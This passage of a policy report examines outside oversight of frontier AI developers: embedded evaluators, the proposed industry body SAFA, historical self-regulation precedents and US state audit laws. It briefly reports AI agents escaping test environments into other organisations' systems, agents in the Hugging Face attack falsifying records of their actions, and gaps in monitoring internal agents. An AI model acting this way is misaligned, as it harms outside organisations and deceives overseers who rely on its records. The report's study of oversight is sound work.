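All of this depends on a complete log. Suppose the developer had 100,000 runs but the log contains only 90,000. The clean sample suggests that at most about 900 of the logged runs went unmonitored, but it provides no information about the other 10,000. If none of those were monitored, the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.9%. An evaluator who doesn't know how many runs are missing can't put any useful limit on the failure rate, so the clean sample can't support the developer's claim.

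A larger sample from the same log would not reveal the runs missing from it. Those runs may be the ones most likely to have gone unmonitored, because a fault that hides an agent from the monitors may also keep it out of the log. The evaluator needs a second source, such as records of how much computing power the company used, to check whether the log accounts for all of it. The evaluator could also start some test runs without telling the staff who keep the log, then check whether those runs appear in it. Both checks require access to the company's systems, so an outsider who receives only a copy of the log cannot do them.

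### Who has started

The publicly known assessments are all at Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows how they stood in early December 2026.

| Evaluator | Developer | Team and timing | Subject | Public findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | One person, three weeks, March | Monitoring of internal agents | Several vulnerabilities |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI | Three people, six days, July and August | The Hugging Face incident | Detailed report with redactions |
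| METR and Redwood | OpenAI | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | Monitoring of internal agents | Broad summary |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Named by early October | Safety practices | None known |
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, reported in October | Safety practices and risks | None known |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, announced in November | Subversion by models | Two reports planned |
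| METR | OpenAI | Announced in November | Misbehaviour in one large training run | None known |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Report planned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Announced in November | The internal workings of models in training | Some publication planned |

METR's team has employee-level access at Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. That is closer to the September pledges than anything OpenAI has announced. Anthropic's other evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

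METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the run, test versions of the model saved along the way, and read the monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a broader study of monitoring but have not settled its scope. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with an assessment in early 2027 that has broader access and lasts about eight weeks.

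Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This work may make the models safer, but it looks more like technical help than outside oversight.

The findings published so far come from the three short assessments that ended by August. They show that outsiders can find real faults in a few weeks, but not yet whether evaluators who stay for months can keep a developer to its promises, or whether a developer will let them publish something seriously damaging.

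### Payment and dependence

An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to soften its findings. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The joint group appears to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture might still do honest work, but a critical report could put its much larger business relationship with Anthropic at risk.

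Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and office space. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves the evaluators dependent on donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Donations may pay for a few pilots, but permanent teams at every frontier developer would need a larger and steadier source of money.

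Unpaid evaluators still depend on the developer for access. OpenAI approves the Transluce employees who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more information. A nonprofit whose reputation depends on inside access may hesitate to publish something that could lose it that access. Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI refused, which would discourage refusals only if the public or a regulator takes notice.

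Personal ties are harder to avoid, because most people with the right skills have worked with the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from assessments of that developer. Other industries also use cooling-off periods. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. A complete ban on past connections would exclude too many qualified people, so disclosure and recusal are more realistic.

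Employees depend on the developer even more than evaluators do. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Evaluators who are allowed to interview staff may still learn little if the staff fear for their jobs.

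### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. An evaluator who spends months in a company's office may overhear how it trains its models, and could later take that knowledge to a competitor. Details of a flaw in the monitoring system could also help someone exploit it. Companies can reduce these risks by vetting evaluators, having them work on company devices and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some ways pose less risk than employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor at any time.

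Legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. AI developers have reason to take this seriously, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". While assessments are voluntary, developers can refuse evaluators to avoid creating records that could be used against them, which is a strong argument for making assessments compulsory.

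None of this justifies hiding that information is missing. Readers can account for a redaction if the evaluator can explain what kind of evidence it removed and whether it affects the conclusions. In the monitoring review published in October, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo and Transluce have limited access, but their agreements are an improvement because they let them explain how restrictions affected their conclusions.

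### Scarce staff

Even generous access is of little use without enough staff. METR has struggled to hire researchers, according to Business Standard. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected to the size of METR's team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that whatever they did not get to would not appear in any press release.

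Six people can still find serious faults, as one person did at Anthropic in March, but their silence about everything else should not reassure anyone. A small team can be more useful by concentrating on the most dangerous activities and publishing a list of what it did not examine.

AI agents can read far more than people can, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If the agents come from the developer being evaluated, they might also share the faults the evaluators are looking for. Evaluators therefore need to check a sample of the agents' work by hand, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

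Large firms such as Accenture could supply more evaluators, while nonprofits such as METR have more experience with dangerous AI behaviour and fewer business ties to the developers. Some American states want to license auditors, which could help companies identify qualified ones but would not create many new experts quickly. Evaluation methods also need improvement. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Evaluators who spend all their time on assessments cannot improve the tests, so a rapid expansion could produce more reports without making them more reliable.

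## An industry-funded standards authority

Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated their own terms for their embedded assessments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to create a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that could set common terms. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members. Such organisations often work under a public regulator, but the three companies are planning this one without government supervision.

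### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading developers already have an industry group for safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the forum in July 2026, although that count leaves out Chinese companies.

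The Forum publishes technical reports on topics like testing for dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. It also helped create a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing this information is useful because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell each other.

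A member that ignores the Forum's advice faces no penalty. The Forum does not inspect or grade its members' safety work, and it cannot delay a release. A new authority would need some of these powers to improve on the Forum.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. There were no established rules for either company to follow. Hassabis told Axios that the action against Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

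His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. AI developers would provide most of the new body's funding, because it would need expensive technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. It would answer to the US government. Independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award in computer science, would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

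The body would choose a set of benchmarks and decide what results make a model "Frontier-class", updating them as AI improved. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would cover foreign and open-weight models but exempt start-ups and academic systems. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

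Starting with voluntary tests makes sense because a bad compulsory test could keep a harmless product off the market. Making the tests compulsory later would be harder, because developers would have a reason to keep finding faults in them and a private body would almost certainly need an act of Congress before it could block a release.

The plan's reach abroad is also uncertain. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Congress could ban the sale of untested models in the United States, but people could still download open weights from elsewhere.

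Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the proposal, though Musk only called it "a good starting point for discussions". *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, also lists several prominent investors among the proposal's supporters.

### An agency or a private body

Dario Amodei agreed that outsiders should test frontier models, but he wanted a government agency to have the final say. In June he had proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Khan explains that OpenAI's blueprint from the same month favoured a third option, strengthening CAISI, the federal testing centre. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the leaders of all three companies supported independent testing and wanted the United States to set the terms. They differed mainly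 over who should have the authority.

A government agency can act against the wishes of every company it regulates, which is hard for a body those companies fund. But an industry body can pay higher salaries and change its tests without a long government procedure, and it may be better protected from politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control.

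Later events at CAISI gave some support to this concern. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). But a private body would have its own problem if companies could withhold money after an unwelcome finding. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring every frontier developer to pay a fixed fee.

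### How the plan lost its public supervisor

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn attributes the failure to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the two men's objections may be why the order lacked support.

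The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. All three signed the White House Accord on 29 September, but it names no federal agency to supervise the companies, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, so they are less certain than the cooperation.

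Wallstreetcn lists four tasks for SAFA:

- supporting third-party tests of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- clarifying how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. The Associated Press reported that CAISI receives $10 million a year, had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. A well-funded industry laboratory could run far more tests. But if SAFA tested models and certified auditors, it would be competing with the organisations it certified. If it only certified them, the quality of oversight would depend on auditors whom the developers might choose and pay.

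Possible leaders include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is a possible scientific adviser. She would bring rare expertise, but METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so she would need to stay out of decisions about certifying METR. The working group had not contacted everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

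Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving out Meta would be surprising, because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House Accord. The companies have not decided how others could join.

As of early December 2026, SAFA is still a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator said SAFA had formally launched in early October, but no known company statement or major news report supports this. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders were still proposing industry standards that developers had yet to agree on.

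Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and said he would spend more time on policy. On 4 December he supported a set of principles for AI at an event hosted by King Charles III. The principles were not meant to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), so they are no substitute for the authority Hassabis proposed.

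### How FINRA gets firms to obey

FINRA's power comes from federal law. Nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the American public has to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can't continue that business. FINRA examines its members, investigates complaints and can fine or suspend them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, the largest penalty FINRA had imposed up to that time.

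The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also change the rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerage firms that serve the public | No legal duty to join; conditions undecided |
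| Changes to rules | The SEC must approve most of them | No government approval |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Appeals | Internal panel, then the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Undecided; Hassabis proposed an independent majority |

SAFA could therefore expel a developer, but the developer could keep training and selling models. Expulsion would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. For example, a government department could buy models only from members in good standing.

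Congress could make membership compulsory, but it would probably also have to restore government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court prevented FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private organisation probably could not put a company out of business on its own. An AI authority that could block releases would face the same objection.

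FINRA also shows that a powerful body can miss a disaster outside its remit. For years, FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm while he ran an enormous fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority to inspect. The SEC had that authority but also missed the fraud. SAFA could make a similar mistake if it concentrated on models about to be released, since the attack on Hugging Face came from internal testing.

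### Nuclear inspectors from rival companies

American nuclear companies created a stricter form of self-regulation after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. They watch the operators, question managers and look for weaknesses that checking compliance with written rules would miss.

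INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It shares the grades with the chief executives of the other companies but does not publish them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how this embarrasses the managers of poorly rated plants in front of the people whose opinion matters most to them. The title refers to the companies' shared fear that another serious accident could ruin the whole industry.

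Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that nuclear operators own, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Operators can't easily avoid this financial pressure because federal rules require them to insure their plants against accidents. Frontier developers have no comparable duty to insure themselves, but if a law required it, insurers could use SAFA's findings in the same way.

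Embarrassment was not always enough to make owners fix the problems INPO found. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little success. The owner acted only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant in 1987 on learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

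American nuclear plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can measure INPO's contribution separately.

The nuclear industry had advantages that AI developers lack. Most electricity companies had local monopolies at the time and did not compete for customers, so a visiting engineer from another company posed little commercial threat. An OpenAI researcher inspecting Google would pose a much greater threat, so SAFA would probably need full-time inspectors with cooling-off periods like those for embedded evaluators. These requirements would make it harder to recruit people with recent experience.

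INPO also keeps much of its work secret. A consumer group sued to see reports that INPO had given the federal regulator, and in 1992 an appeals court allowed the regulator to keep them confidential. Secrecy encourages plant staff to admit mistakes, but it means the public has to rely on the regulator to know when something is seriously wrong. Under the current plan, there would be no regulator for SAFA to tell about serious problems.

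The spread of INPO's method abroad is the most encouraging part of the precedent. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. Its members, who came from both sides of the Cold War, began visiting one another's plants. They accepted these visits partly because the visitors were fellow operators who could not punish them. The association did not prevent the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, although the plant's owner was a member. Its members later agreed to more frequent reviews.

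### Responsible Care

The chemical industry chose a weaker arrangement. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies in Canada began a programme called Responsible Care. The American industry's trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside inspections, and it did not expel members for breaking the codes.

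In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggested that some companies had joined to benefit from the programme's good name without doing what it required.

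Joining was voluntary, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. A later paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), tried to correct for this and still estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air emissions by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 70%. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies may therefore follow a voluntary code more carefully when it also protects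 them.

If AI developers behave similarly, SAFA might work well against the theft of model weights, which would hurt the developer directly. It would be less reliable against harm to outsiders, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, unless the developer expected to pay for the damage. Inspections and penalties matter most for risks to outsiders, and SAFA's plans for penalties are still unknown.

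### Competition law

An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually allow companies to set technical standards together if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. So developers could probably agree on how to test a model or report an incident.

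An agreement to release models more slowly would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence and said such arguments belonged in Congress. Developers who agreed to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

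Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Amodei has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to discuss pacing. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House Accord might serve this purpose, because it has the companies meet regularly to set safety standards.

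The president's support would be weak protection. It may discourage federal officials from suing, but it does not change the Sherman Act. State governments and private companies can still sue, and a private company that wins can recover three times its losses.

Government supervision would help here as well. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stockbrokers' fixed commissions were exempt from competition law because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. SAFA would have no such protection without a law. Until Congress passes one, its safest course is to set standards for testing and reporting, keep competitors' release dates confidential and let each developer decide its own pace. The industry-wide slowdown is therefore the part of Hassabis's proposal that a private body is least able to carry out.

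### Who gets to write the standards

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of using safety as cover for a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to those companies writing them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* adds the common objection that compliance costs fall hardest on smaller developers.

Gomez's worry has a precedent. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit filled a meeting of a private fire-safety association with their supporters, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. Many building codes followed the association's standards, so the vote put plastic conduit at a disadvantage across the country. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against one of the steel companies.

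Open-weight developers have a particular reason to want a vote. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and suspend abusive users. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards. If SAFA required developers to monitor every user, even a harmless open model would fail a standard that closed models could meet.

Supporters of SAFA can answer that this difference reflects a real danger, because nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. In July Hassabis warned that open models could have serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, beyond any government's control. He would exempt start-ups and give open-source developers representatives on the board. Keeping both features would answer much of the criticism, but SAFA might then begin without the open developers whose models could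 cause irreversible harm. A fairer standard would measure how much damage a model could do as released, instead of requiring a particular safeguard.

SAFA could also leave the writing of standards to a more open group. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, governments, academics and civil society groups to develop a framework for managing frontier risks. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes OpenAI's support for another effort, the Appia Foundation, which plans open specifications that third parties could use to check whether AI systems meet international standards. SAFA could adopt the results of these efforts and concentrate on certifying auditors and investigating failures.

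Consensus takes time, though, and the technology is moving quickly. David Robinson, who recently left a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, said in October that the gap between generations of models is "measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). He also called self-policing "no substitute for hard law". SAFA may need to start with temporary standards from its founders, which could expire on a set date unless a wider group approves them.

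## American state laws on outside audits

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a step from transparency to verification, because the earlier laws relied on documents that developers wrote about themselves. In September 2026 California added two laws that regulate auditors instead of developers.

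| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Who chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 | No audit required |
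| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Show expertise and independence; report yearly | Loss of recognition | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an audit |
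| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls required by state law | Register and meet independence rules | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | The company under audit |

### Which developers the laws cover

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

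Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic information about each model and report incidents, but they don't need a framework or an auditor. This spares start-ups some expense, but a company with billions from investors and few customers could train a very capable model without becoming a "large" developer.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law still lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, but they must follow the frameworks they publish and can now face a penalty if they don't.

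The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. As a result, none of the three states lets officials stop a release because a model is dangerous.

Illinois has a market-access condition. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

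### Incidents, and the record so far

The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
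- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

These definitions leave it unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the attack would probably be reportable only as deception. The agents falsified records of their actions, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. But a lawyer could argue that the falsified records did not materially increase catastrophic risk. If the most serious known loss of control in 2026 is a borderline case, many smaller warnings will go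 unreported.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In California and Illinois, the deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states also exempt the reports from public records requests.

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in force. The number of incidents developers have reported under it is not public, and California's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. Illinois will publish its first summary by January 2029.

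No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known either. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI disputed this, saying its framework did not require those safeguards in that case. Vague promises may be as hard to enforce under SB 53 as under consumer law. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may clarify what state law requires, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

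### A developer's first Illinois audit

SB 315 had unusually broad support. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to the Daily Herald, amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, and delayed the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

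Suppose a developer that has trained a frontier model first passes $500 million in revenue in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2028, and the audit requirement applies to it 90 days later, at the end of March.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the law does not define this term. The rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it excludes a consulting firm that earns far more from other work for the developer than from the audit. Independence standards for embedded evaluators are meant to prevent this kind of conflict.

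The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reporting. These include publishing a framework, following it, assessing the risks of using models inside the company, and making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

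For example, the developer might promise in its framework that software monitors all internal agents. The auditor can ask for the records and the unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The law guarantees access to "materials" but does not mention staff interviews or system tests, so whether the auditor can run its own test of the monitoring may depend on what counts as reasonably necessary.

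Employees may also hesitate to help outside auditors. Illinois protects staff who handle safety incidents if they take serious concerns to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside auditors, so this part of the law might not protect employees like the two who believed OpenAI had dismissed them over contact with outside evaluators.

The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, the audit methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report, but the law does not clearly entitle the state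 to see it on request.

### After a bad finding

If the auditor found that the software had missed a whole category of agents, they would explain the failure in the report and recommend improvements. SB 315 sets no deadline for making those improvements and does not require the developer to stop using the agents in the meantime.

The attorney general could sue, because failing to follow a published framework is a violation. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and a smaller share for a larger developer. A thorough audit could also cost about $1 million. METR and Redwood spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents alone for their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. A company that cared only about money might risk the penalty rather than pay for an audit.

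Publicity and lawsuits are probably the stronger incentives. SB 315 does not let private citizens sue over violations, but leaves their other legal rights intact. If the unmonitored agents later damaged another company's systems, that company could use the published report as evidence.

The developer can also avoid another bad finding more easily by changing its framework to promise less. It would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would check its conduct against the weaker promise.

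### How California's audits stayed voluntary

California considered mandatory audits before Illinois did. A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give what the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

SB 813 changed even more. Senator Jerry McNerney's original proposal let private bodies certify AI models as safe and gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators first replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. They later dropped the presumption and planned a new state commission,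 then dropped the commission too.

Under the law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an existing state agency is to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit. McNerney's office called the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

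State recognition could still matter in court. If an AI system harms someone, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This is a sensible compromise because a careful developer gets some benefit from an audit, and an injured person can still argue that the audit was poor or that the company ignored it.

AB 1405, signed the same day, is compulsory for auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must be on a public register. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work or assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. It also requires them to tell the client about gaps in the evidence they received. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the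 final law bans this only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company the day after finishing a favourable report.

Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own professional rules. This will help large accounting firms enter the market quickly, though few of their staff will have studied how an AI agent evades monitoring. Fees could discourage smaller specialists. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that running the scheme under the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year.

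The two states' timelines are also poorly aligned. Developers need auditors under Illinois law in 2028, a year before California's register becomes compulsory, and California might not recognise its first verification organisations until after the Illinois audits have begun.

### Reverse federalism

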